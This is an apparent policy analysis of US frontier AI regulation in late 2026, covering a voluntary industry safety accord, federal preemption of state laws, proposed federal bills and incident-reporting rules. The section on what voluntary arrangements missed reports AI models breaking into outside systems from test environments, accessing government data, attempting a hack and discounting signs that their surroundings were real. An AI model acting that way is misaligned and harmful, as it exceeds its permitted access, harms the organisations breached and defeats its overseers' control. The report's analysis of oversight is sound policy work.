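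*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page text describes four layers of control. A company's staff monitor what its models can do during training and use, and make sure that the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all three and makes sure that problems are fixed.

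The Accord had no deadlines at first. The White House AI task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), and agreed on dates with the companies on 3 December. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable | 31 December 2026 |
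| Internal controls | Put minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The companies committed to having minimum standards but only "will aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is also no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and meet its deadline without any audit taking place in 2027.

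Even so, the Accord could bring in outside auditors sooner than any state will, since Illinois does not require them until 2028. But Illinois sets conditions on auditors' independence and on publication that the pledges of 3 December lack. The pledges let each company write its own minimum standards, so a company could pass its audit with weak standards, as it could in Illinois.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding," but it creates no new legal duties. State law could still give some of its promises legal force. If a large developer wrote the Accord's controls into the safety framework that California requires it to publish, the state could sue it for failing to follow them. This gives companies a reason to leave the Accord's controls out of their frameworks.

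### What the voluntary arrangements caught and missed

The voluntary arrangements have had some success. In September 2025 CAISI published security weaknesses in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses decide whether to use them. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the first version of Mythos to about 40 organisations without a legal order, which gave defenders time to find and fix flaws. These examples show that companies can act responsibly without compulsion and that government testers can be useful without legal powers. They are weaker evidence of what companies would do when caution would hurt their business and a competitor is ready to release its own model.

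The voluntary arrangements did not prevent the break-ins that summer. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents during tests. Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website. Three of the companies that signed the Accord had already lost control of models during testing.

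Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains how the company's own cases happened. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems around them were real and carried on with their tasks. A pre-release test of the model could have shown that it was good at hacking, but not that the company's test environment was connected to the internet, and the danger arose before any release.

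A new regulator might have missed this too. The state offices would not have received reports of most of these hacks, and an office that examined only finished models would have had no reason to inspect how companies isolated their tests. To reduce the risk, officials would need the power to inspect companies' internal testing or order companies to secure it. Trahan's November proposal for corrective orders might give them that power, depending on the final text.

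Less than three weeks after Anthropic disclosed its fourth case, the six companies in the Accord promised to stop their models from entering other systems in unintended ways. Congress could not have passed a law in that time. This speed is the best practical argument for voluntary arrangements, but the promise gives outsiders no way to check whether a company has kept it. The auditors might eventually provide one, if they look at test environments and publish what they find.

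The June directive is harder for opponents of new powers to explain. The administration took the danger seriously, and it turned to compulsion rather than relying on its testing agreement with Anthropic or the framework it had announced ten days earlier. In addition, the warning came from another company, although CAISI's agreement was supposed to help the government find such problems itself.

The government acted within days under existing laws, which opponents of a new agency can cite as proof that none is needed. But it relied on a legal theory that a court might reject, targeted a company already in dispute with the administration, and published no criteria that would let outsiders judge whether the dispute had played a part. Anthropic itself wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," according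 to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Only Congress can create that process for the whole country. The Accord's signatories accepted that turning their own promises into law might eventually make sense.

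## The case for one national rule

Congress could regulate frontier models without overriding state laws, but the White House, large industry groups and the sponsors of the June draft wanted it to override at least some of them. They argue that companies build a model once and use it everywhere, so one state's rule affects all the others, and that complying with differing rules takes time and money. They also see catastrophic risk as a national security matter, which states lack the classified information and experts to judge, and they object to a few large states legislating for the rest.

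### One model for fifty states

One argument for a single national rule is that AI crosses state lines. Obernolte and Trahan wrote in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50." The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon." Lawfare reported that Obernolte has described AI as "very clearly an interstate commerce issue."

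Supporters of a single national rule are right that one state's rules on model development would affect users in other states. A company can turn off a chatbot feature for users in one state, but training a separate frontier model for them would cost far too much. If New York required a new safeguard during training, users in Texas would get the model with that safeguard too, so in practice the strictest state would set the rule for the whole country.

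That fact weakens another of the sponsors' arguments, that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough." If a California law leads a company to make its model refuse to help build weapons, people in Ohio are safer as well. Ohio's officials, however, do not get incident reports or the power to sue under California's law. Congress could give them both by setting minimum federal rules, without displacing any state law.

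### What differing rules cost

Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, an industry group, wrote that more than 1,000 state AI bills "throttle investment, burden small business, and hand our global competitors the edge" (O'Bagy).

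Such counts cover every kind of AI bill, most of which never pass. State legislators introduced 1,134 in 2025 and enacted 131, according to CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). These figures come from a list last updated on 10 July 2025, before governors signed any of the three frontier laws, so the 131 include none of them.

Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. S&P Global (2025) reported the figure as the saving from a ten-year pause on state AI rules. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

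Cheaper government contracts account for $39 billion of the total. The federal government spends about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or roughly $1.3 trillion over ten years. CCIA's own research found that AI makes workers who use it 15 percent more productive. Wagener assumed that uniform rules would raise contractors' use of AI by 20 percent. Taking 20 percent of 15 percent gives a productivity gain of 3 percent, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion.

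The remaining $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, had projected that AI would make the American economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035, a gain CCIA estimated at about $660 billion for that year. Wagener multiplied each year's extra output by 17.3 percent, the average share of the economy that the federal government collects, and added up the results for the ten years.

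Penn Wharton estimated the effect of AI, but Wagener credited the whole gain to preemption. That would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy for ten years unless Congress overrode state laws. Wagener's own assumption about contractors gives a much smaller figure. If uniform rules raised AI use by 20 percent across the economy, and output rose in proportion, preemption would account for one sixth of the gain, or about $94 billion in revenue. Even this smaller figure depends on the 20 percent increase, for which CCIA offers no evidence.

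In another version of the estimate, Wagener put the benefit at up to $269 billion, with $65 billion from contract savings and up to $204 billion from tax revenue. That version has larger contract savings but less than half the tax revenue, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

CCIA's article does not estimate any company's cost of complying with a state law. It also leaves out the harm that state laws might prevent and the cost of obeying any federal rules that replaced them. CCIA warns that a firm might have to "certify one model for California and another for New York," but neither state's frontier law requires anyone to certify a model. The critics quoted by S&P Global objected to preemption on other grounds and offered no competing figure.

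Suppose a company needs ten employees, at $300,000 a year each, to comply with each state's frontier law, and has to repeat all the work for each state. Three laws would cost it $9 million a year, or about 1.8 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Fifty laws would cost $150 million, or about 30 percent. The burden therefore depends on how much the laws differ. At present they share most of their definitions, so a company can do much of the work once.

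### One incident, three states

The rules for reporting a serious incident show how much duplication there would be. By early 2027 all three frontier laws will be in force. Suppose a large developer then loses control of a model during an internal test, and the model interferes with a building's machinery and injures two people. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March, the developer's engineers know enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has happened. They confirm it on Wednesday 3 March.

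| State | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Illinois | Emergency Management Agency | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| Illinois | Attorney General | 9 a.m. on 4 March |
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 18 March |

The 72-hour period in New York and Illinois starts on Monday, when the engineers have good reason to believe the incident happened. California's 15-day period starts on Wednesday, when they confirm it. If the model still put lives at risk, the developer would also have to give the 24-hour warning that all three states require.

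The developer has four recipients and two deadlines, but the three states define the incident in the same way, so it can write one report by 4 March and send it to all four. A single national filing would save it little more than some legal checking and three extra submissions. A federal floor would probably add a fifth recipient, although California could choose to accept the federal report instead of requiring a separate one.

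The developer could face higher costs after the report. Officials in three states might ask different questions, and three attorneys general could sue over the same late or false report. Each state's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so the developer could owe up to $3 million for one mistake.

The cost argument is stronger for future rules than for current ones. New York's office can add reporting duties. If it required reports on near misses while Illinois required different technical records, a single report would no longer satisfy both states. A national standard would prevent that, but states could also prevent much of it by continuing to copy one another's rules.

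### Security and expertise

The White House says that states should not regulate AI development because it has "key foreign policy and national security implications." The federal government also has experts and classified information that states lack.

Charlie Bullock makes a detailed case for federal expertise, even though he opposes broad preemption. Illinois requires yearly audits but gives its agency no general power to write rules for them. The statute refers to "generally accepted auditing standards," and the developer pays the auditor. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by causing developers the least trouble. A federal agency with rulemaking power could license auditors, set minimum requirements for their work and revoke the licences of auditors who approved everything.

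Bullock finds a similar weakness in California. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. The state has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors usually do. New York could write stricter rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

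These are good reasons for Congress to create federal duties and fund their enforcement, but weaker reasons to remove state duties, because a state office can collect a report on a model without stopping federal experts from testing it. To justify preemption on security grounds, its supporters need to show that state laws interfere with federal work.

A state could require a company to publish a weakness that federal officials wanted to keep secret, or it could collect sensitive reports and fail to protect them from hackers. Current state laws reduce these risks by allowing redactions and, in California, by keeping incident reports confidential. The security argument for a national rule would be stronger if a state required companies to hand over dangerous test results in full.

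### Large states and the rest

The argument about fairness came up at a House hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Digital Liberty's *Choosing America Over California in AI* reports that one speaker said the constitutional order "does not condone one state to intentionally and substantially interfere with another." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute accused states of "importing European-style technocratic regulatory policies to America" (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

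About four fifths of Americans live outside California, New York and Illinois, and they have no vote for the legislators whose rules may shape the models they use. That is a serious objection to a law like SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under that ban, a California court could have kept a product from customers in every state. The objection is much weaker against SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, so people in other states can still use the same models and can also read the documents.

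Preemption can also restrict the states it is supposed to protect. Texas has its own AI law, which includes a ban on developing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. Bullock thinks the June draft would almost certainly have displaced it. Texans would have been free of California's rules on AI development but would have lost some of their own. This argument therefore supports a national law that Congress has debated and voted on, but gives little support to a pause, which would leave voters in every state without a rule.

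### The White House framework of March 2026

The White House published its recommendations for Congress in March 2026. Kratsios told Fox News that the country needed "one national policy — not a 50-state patchwork of laws." The last of the document's seven parts deals with state laws. The others cover subjects including children's safety, the electricity costs of data centres, copyright, free speech and jobs.

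The White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to replace them with a "minimally burdensome national standard." It named three things states should not do:

- regulate AI development;
- unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be lawful without it;
- penalise developers when somebody else uses their models unlawfully.

States would keep their general laws, including those that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers. They could also set rules for their own use of AI, for example in schools and police departments, and decide where companies build data centres.

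The framework says much less about what federal law should require of frontier developers. It recommends that national security agencies have the technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for the risks, partly by consulting developers. It does not recommend mandatory safety frameworks, audits or incident reports. It opposes "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and prefers existing regulators and industry-led standards.

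The technology industry praised the framework for this and for protecting developers from liability under state law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). But if frontier models are too important to national security for states to regulate, as the White House argues, it is hard to see why the federal government should rely on consulting the companies that make them.

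### How the preemption clauses compare

Andy Jung argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that preemption belongs to Congress. Jung is a lawyer at TechFreedom, a technology policy group that favours light regulation. He points out that lawsuits "can only tackle one law at a time" and that whoever sues must prove each law unconstitutional. A statute can set aside a whole category of laws, so the definition of that category matters a great deal.

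| | White House, March | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Regulate AI development, unduly burden lawful uses or penalise developers for others' unlawful acts | Specifically regulate the development of any AI model | Impose new duties on frontier risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting | Fall below the federal minimum |
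| End date | None given | Three years after enactment | None in the sponsors' summary | Full text to follow |
| Main federal duties on frontier developers | None | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | The same, with minimum requirements for frameworks | Adds corrective orders |
| New York's 72-hour deadline | Probably displaced | Displaced for models in development, but might survive after release | Unclear | Kept |

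The June draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would have barred state laws "specifically regulating" the development, including training, of models of any size, while the main federal safety duties would have applied only to frontier developers. A company that adapted a small model to screen job applicants would therefore have faced neither state rules on how it built the model nor the main federal duties.

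The draft preserved general laws, the right to sue under state common law and rules on activities after a model's release. The last exception might be hard to apply. For example, a state might forbid companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. That law would regulate a finished product, but a company might be able to comply only by changing how it trains the model. The Future of Privacy Forum expected uncertainty over such laws.

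Bullock thinks courts would look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow California to regulate. A court could use the same reasoning to strike down a state chatbot law that worked as an order to developers. But no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so nobody can be sure how courts would read it.

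The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a narrower preemption clause. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in a summary that it "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies." States could not impose new duties on developers in the three areas where the bill itself creates duties. They could still pass laws that protect minors, govern how people use AI or set rules for their own purchases. The clause is close to what Bullock calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules only where it supplies federal rules of the same kind. He considers one-to-one preemption a very reasonable compromise.

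The summary leaves unclear whether the clause would override existing state laws. According to the summary, the clause would bar "new substantive obligations," which might spare laws already in force, but it is also aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. If those laws survived, companies would still face three state systems as well as the federal one. If they did not, New York would lose its own reporting system before anyone knew how well the federal replacement worked.

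*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines risk transparency to include disclosure "to any State, member of the public, or other person." A state therefore could not create a new duty for developers to tell it about a dangerous model but, oddly, nothing in the summary's list of three areas would stop it from banning the model's release. A developer could still argue in court that such a ban conflicted with the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers.

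The November revision of Trahan's bill would set a federal floor, extending basic protections to every state. This would address the complaint that people's protections depend on their zip code. But New York could keep its shorter deadline, and developers would still have to follow a patchwork of state rules.

Jung describes a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would preempt only state laws that conflict with it. He also thinks a bill by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell could displace state laws without expressly preempting them, by making CAISI central to federal AI policy. That seems unlikely if CAISI's standards remain voluntary, because voluntary standards don't regulate a field thoroughly enough to exclude state law.

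Even within the industry, not everyone supports broad preemption. Jung quotes Anthropic's view that preemption should be "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority."

### Preemption without federal duties

The main objection to preemption is that it could remove state rules and put nothing in their place. Bullock says the 2025 moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing." The March framework has the same weakness for frontier models. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, similarly said that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and offers nothing in return (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

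The draft required outside audits every six months, more often than any of the three states does, and let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety frameworks. On catastrophic risk, these provisions were stronger than the state rules they would have replaced, so Haworth is wrong that the draft offered nothing. Haworth is right, however, that it would have displaced state protections for children and consumers without replacing them all.

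Supporters of preemption can also point out that general laws on fraud and negligence would still apply, though these laws do not require a company to disclose that a model is dangerous before it causes harm.

The June draft would have created another gap by barring state laws as soon as it was enacted while giving developers up to a year to hire their first federal auditor. The audit section and the bar on state laws would both have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, which left time for only four or five audits. The shared end date had one advantage, since states could have filled the gap if Congress let the federal audits lapse. Congress could close the gap at the start by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty took effect.

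Federal duties also have little effect if the government does not enforce them. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of concerns about AI safety. Obernolte and Trahan propose "one clear national standard backed by both federal and state enforcement." Both of their texts would let state attorneys general sue companies for breaking the federal rules.

Under the July bill's section on independent verification, the federal Attorney General could still take over from the states. A state could not start a case against a company while a federal case over the same violation was pending, and any state case already under way would pause. State cases could resume if the federal case ended without a binding decision, so a lenient federal settlement might end them permanently. Congress could prevent this by letting states object to a settlement before a judge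 approved it.

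## The case for state laws

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models, while California, New York and Illinois each had one. Supporters of state laws start from this difference. They also argue that states can try different rules and copy the ones that work, that state attorneys general can sue a company even if the president opposes it, and that a federal ceiling would freeze the rules while the technology kept changing.

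These supporters come from both parties. In June 2026 more than 200 Republican and Democratic state legislators from 42 states signed a letter urging Congress not to preempt state AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*. They wrote that social media had shown the danger of letting companies write their own rules. They also predicted that the industry would use the June draft's broad wording to attack state laws that the draft's sponsors had not meant to displace. Republican state lawmakers had already objected when the Trump administration tried to stop laws protecting children online in Utah, Florida and other states, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*.

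Senator Marsha Blackburn co-sponsored a five-year version of the 2025 moratorium and then turned against it. She said that until Congress passed protections of its own, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (quoted in Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, said in a story carried by ArcaMax that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts."

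### Congress has not acted

Nicole Alvarez, writing for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that state legislators learned from the debate over privacy not to wait for Congress. Congress discussed a general privacy law for years and never passed one, so people in states that waited got no protection. Alvarez adds that the companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws often opposed the federal privacy bills that would have replaced it.

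That charge is harder to make about frontier AI, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). But the complaint about delay still holds. In September 2026 members of both parties were still pressing House leaders to act, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

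Americans seem to want more AI regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. This helps explain why state legislators keep passing laws, but it does not show that people prefer state rules to federal ones.

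States have good reason to legislate now because Congress has not acted. That reason would not justify keeping every state law once Congress had passed a strong one, so the rest of the case for state laws depends on what states can do that the federal government cannot.

### Are the states really laboratories?

Supporters often call the states laboratories of democracy. The states have tried different approaches, and these experiments are useful if states wait for the results and then adopt what worked. So far they have had little time to do either.

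Colorado made the boldest attempt to regulate AI in general. Its 2024 law covered systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those on hiring or housing, and required developers to document the systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. In May, Governor Jared Polis signed a much lighter replacement based on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements."

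Colorado therefore corrected a law that its governor had doubts about, without help from Congress. But it did so before the law had applied to anyone, so nobody found out whether the original would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost. xAI and the Justice Department had also sued over the law, and the state rewrote it before a court ruled. It is therefore hard to tell how much legislators were responding to flaws they saw in the law and how much to legal pressure.

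The frontier laws have a similar weakness. California's first summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, but New York and Illinois had already copied most of SB 53's definitions by July 2026. The two states could not have known how well those definitions worked.

So far the states have mainly tested which rules a legislature can pass and a governor will sign. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that after governors vetoed or derailed wide-ranging bills, lawmakers came back with narrower ones, on subjects such as chatbots for children and preventing catastrophes. This is useful to Congress, but evidence about which rules prevent harm would be more useful. Better evidence could come from 2027, when New York can use its rulemaking power, and from 2028, when Illinois begins yearly audits but California does not.

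### Nine frameworks compared

The most careful study of state legislation is a CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026. Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta compared the duties in nine texts and whom each text covered. Six were state bills: SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that had not passed. The others were the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, the commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, and a framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators.

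All nine contain four duties for developers:

- write a safety framework and keep it up to date;
- publish it, often with redactions;
- assess whether a model has dangerous abilities;
- take steps to reduce the risks.

The laws and bills differ in scope. SB 1047 would have put duties on developers, owners of computing clusters and auditors, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. About eighteen of the models that Epoch AI tracked in May 2026 met the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and three met the usual American threshold. Michigan's bill would cover models that cost as little as $5 million to train if the developer had spent $100 million in a year, apparently to include cheap but capable models like DeepSeek's R1. European law counts a single death or a serious violation of fundamental rights as a serious incident, while the American bills focus on dozens of deaths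 or $1 billion in damage.

CSIS found that the most demanding proposals failed and the modest ones passed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and none of the later state bills kept its shutdown requirement. New York dropped a ban on releasing models that posed too great a risk. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect": once California had a law that the industry could accept, New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. Illinois, an important exception, kept mandatory audits after California and New York had dropped them.

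This agreement would be much stronger evidence that the four duties are the right ones if nine legislatures had reached them independently. But Scott Wiener wrote two of the six state bills, and many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups worked on both the American and the European texts. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired a group that helped write the European code. CSIS also compared only what the texts require, not what they achieve.

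CSIS itself describes the shared duties as a minimum that everyone could accept, and most leading companies already claimed to perform them. It cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute index, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for abilities that could aid biological or cyber terrorism. A law requiring companies to describe their existing practices will do little if those practices are poor.

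The convergence supports state action because it weakens the complaint that companies face fifty incompatible rules. It also shows that these four duties are ready to become a national rule. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan adopted them, and CSIS traces the draft's use of private verifiers to laws in Virginia and Connecticut. Congress could enact the shared duties now with little loss of experimentation. It has less reason to settle points on which states still differ, such as compulsory audits, because a federal ceiling imposed in 2027 would end those experiments before they produced results.

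### Enforcers who do not answer to the president

Federal officials may be unwilling to act against a company that the president favours. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) insists in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that penalties must not be "subject to political whims." State attorneys general offer some protection, because most are elected and none works for the president. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, while the White House was relying on the company's voluntary promises.

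Having several enforcers also guards against lax enforcement in any one state. California has a strong economic interest in keeping AI companies happy, and New York and Illinois have a weaker one. If California's attorney general hesitates to sue, the Illinois attorney general still can. The drawback is that an ambitious attorney general may bring a weak case for publicity.

This is a strong argument for letting states enforce the rules, but it does not show that they need to write them. Congress could set one standard and let every attorney general sue under it, as it did with nutrition labels and as the Obernolte and Trahan texts both propose. About 47 more states could then act against frontier developers than can under a frontier law today. But if Congress set a weak standard, the attorneys general would have little to enforce.

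### Keeping up with the technology

To show how quickly AI changes, Alvarez points out that there were no large language models a decade before the 2025 moratorium, so a ten-year ban passed then would have stopped states from responding to any of them. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, told reporters that self-government means "people being able to respond in real time" to such a development.

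Supporters of a pause answer that it need not last long. Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market group, and its allies argued in a letter that a temporary ban would give Congress time to write a balanced law, while existing laws continued to apply, without "locking in a permanent regulatory outcome." This is a fair reply to the charge that preemption would be permanent. But even the three years in the June draft would be a long time for frontier AI. California's list of critical safety incidents was less than a year old when the hacks of summer 2026 exposed gaps in it.

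States can be slow too, and a federal agency that could write new rules might respond sooner than fifty legislatures. The danger of a freeze is therefore greatest when Congress writes the details into a statute and bars states from adding to them, and much smaller when a regulator has the power, staff and will to raise the standard.

### How Congress divided earlier technologies

In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that when Congress preempted state law, it usually did so for one of three reasons: to stop conflicting rules from fragmenting a national industry, to restrain a single state whose rule would otherwise bind everyone, or to use federal expertise.

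| Technology | What prompted Congress | Federal rule | Role of the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft that followed separate rules | One system of airspace rules, from 1958 | None over airspace and, from 1978, none over airline rates, routes or services |
| Car emissions | Other states considered following California | National limits | California could seek a waiver |
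| Nutrition labels | Many states considered their own labels in the late 1980s | One national label | Enforce the federal rules |
| Genetically modified food | Vermont required labels | A weaker national standard | No labelling rules of their own |
| Nuclear power | Accidents and the need for expertise | Federal licences and inspections | None over reactor safety |

The fight over car emissions limits is the closest match to the politics of AI regulation in 2026. California set the first limits in the early 1960s. Carmakers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case that no other state needed to copy. They asked for a national standard only when New York and Pennsylvania began to consider their own limits. Similarly, leading AI developers published their federal blueprints after several states had begun to legislate. The comparison fails in one important way, because inspectors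 can measure a car's emissions but there is no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. This makes it harder to say whether a state's AI rule is stricter than the federal one.

Nuclear power is the best parallel for the risks of frontier AI, because judging them takes rare skills and secret information. Federal review of medicines is similar. In both fields, Congress set up expert agencies as well as limiting what states could do. The Food and Drug Administration has thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. CAISI's budget would pay for a few dozen people. These cases support creating a federal regulator for frontier models, and doing so before removing the state laws. But a single regulator can also be a bottleneck for the industry, and critics blame both agencies for slowing innovation.

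Aviation is a weaker parallel because aircraft that share airspace may collide unless they follow the same rules, whereas a developer can satisfy a second state by sending another report.

The Carnegie study only partly supports the case for state laws on frontier models. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought broad preemption was unnecessary because most state laws dealt with local uses of AI and only Colorado had gone much further. Colorado's retreat has since strengthened that conclusion. But Fu and Phillips-Robins also thought federal rules made the most sense for model development, since developers sell much the same product everywhere and the worst risks concern national security. They suggested that Congress begin with transparency.

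### Expertise and effects beyond state borders

Many state legislatures meet for only part of the year and have few technical staff. Fu and Phillips-Robins expect federal agencies to find it much easier to hire people who can evaluate frontier models. A small state that wrote its own danger thresholds might well get them wrong.

States have mostly avoided that problem by copying one another and by requiring disclosure, which takes less expertise than deciding which models are safe. They can also get outside help. ARI opened a state policy operation in September 2026 to find new bills and advise their sponsors, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026). Its head, Brad Carson, said this would help get ahead of industry campaigns. But legislators who lack their own experts may end up choosing between a draft from a safety group and one from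 a lobbyist. These approaches are good enough for laws that require developers to publish a framework, but much less so for laws that let a state block a model's release.

A more basic objection comes from a common theory in economics, which holds that the most local government able to manage a problem should do so, as long as it bears the full effects of its decisions. State rules on frontier models do not meet that condition, because they also affect people outside the state.

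Supporters of state laws can answer that the harm also crosses borders. A state that did nothing about a model able to help make a virus would put other states' residents at risk. The theory therefore favours a federal rule over a state rule, but it does not favour having no rule. Preempting state laws without creating federal duties would leave frontier models with no rule.

A remaining objection to state laws is that one state could set policy for the whole country. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food is an example of when Congress might be right to step in. Fu and Phillips-Robins identify three conditions for doing so: the state's rule is out of line with the others, it is a bad rule, and it is likely to become the national standard in practice. Vermont's law met all three. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no additional risk, and about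 half the states had similar proposals pending. The current frontier laws already influence companies nationwide, but three large states share their main terms, and experts have not reached comparable agreement that frontier models are safe. If one state alone banned the release of risky models, its law would be more like Vermont's.

Congress overrode Vermont less than a month after its law took effect, which suggests that it can deal with an extreme state law. This seems to contradict another claim by supporters of state laws, that Congress is too slow to protect the public. But the history suggests that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears many state rules more than one federal rule, so it may correct a law that companies hate faster than it fills a gap that they like. If so, an excessive state law is easier to fix than a missing one, though even a short ban could be expensive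 for a company with a model ready to sell.

### Preemption with conditions

ARI, which stands between the two camps, would let Congress displace some state rules on frontier models, but only in return for strong federal duties. Its conditions include mandatory government standards, tests before release, independent checks and a fair procedure for stopping a dangerous model. ARI says a bill that does not meet these conditions "must not preempt any state law regulating frontier AI." Even a bill that met them could displace state law only in the specific area it regulated, such as testing for catastrophic risks.

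The group's blueprint of August 2026 is more generous to the states. It proposes what ARI calls compliance equivalence: a company that obeys a federal rule has also obeyed a state rule if the federal one covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. States could still demand more. The effect on incident reports might look like this:

| State rule | Federal rule | What the company must do |
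|---|---|---|
| Report within 15 days | Report the same incidents within 72 hours | Obey the federal rule only |
| Report within 72 hours | Report the same incidents within 72 hours | Obey the federal rule only |
| Report within 72 hours | Report the same incidents within 15 days | Obey both |
| Report near misses | No rule on near misses | Obey the state rule |

Unlike an ordinary federal floor, this would remove duplicate work. It would also keep pressure on Congress, because a weak federal law would displace almost no state law. Companies that obeyed the federal rules could still be sued under state law. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

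The proposal does less to address the objection that one state could set policy for everyone, since a state could still go beyond the federal rules and ban a model's release. State offices might also lose information. If a federal report satisfied New York's law, New York's office might not see it unless federal officials shared it.

The hardest question is who would decide whether two rules are equivalent. If a state gives companies 72 hours to report a short list of incidents, and the federal government gives them 15 days to report a much longer list, either rule could be called more protective. Broadband Breakfast raises the same problem with the floor in Trahan's November revision. If the Commerce Department decided, an administration that disliked state laws could declare a weak federal rule equivalent to a strong state one. Courts would be more independent but slower, and companies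 would not know which rule to follow in the meantime.

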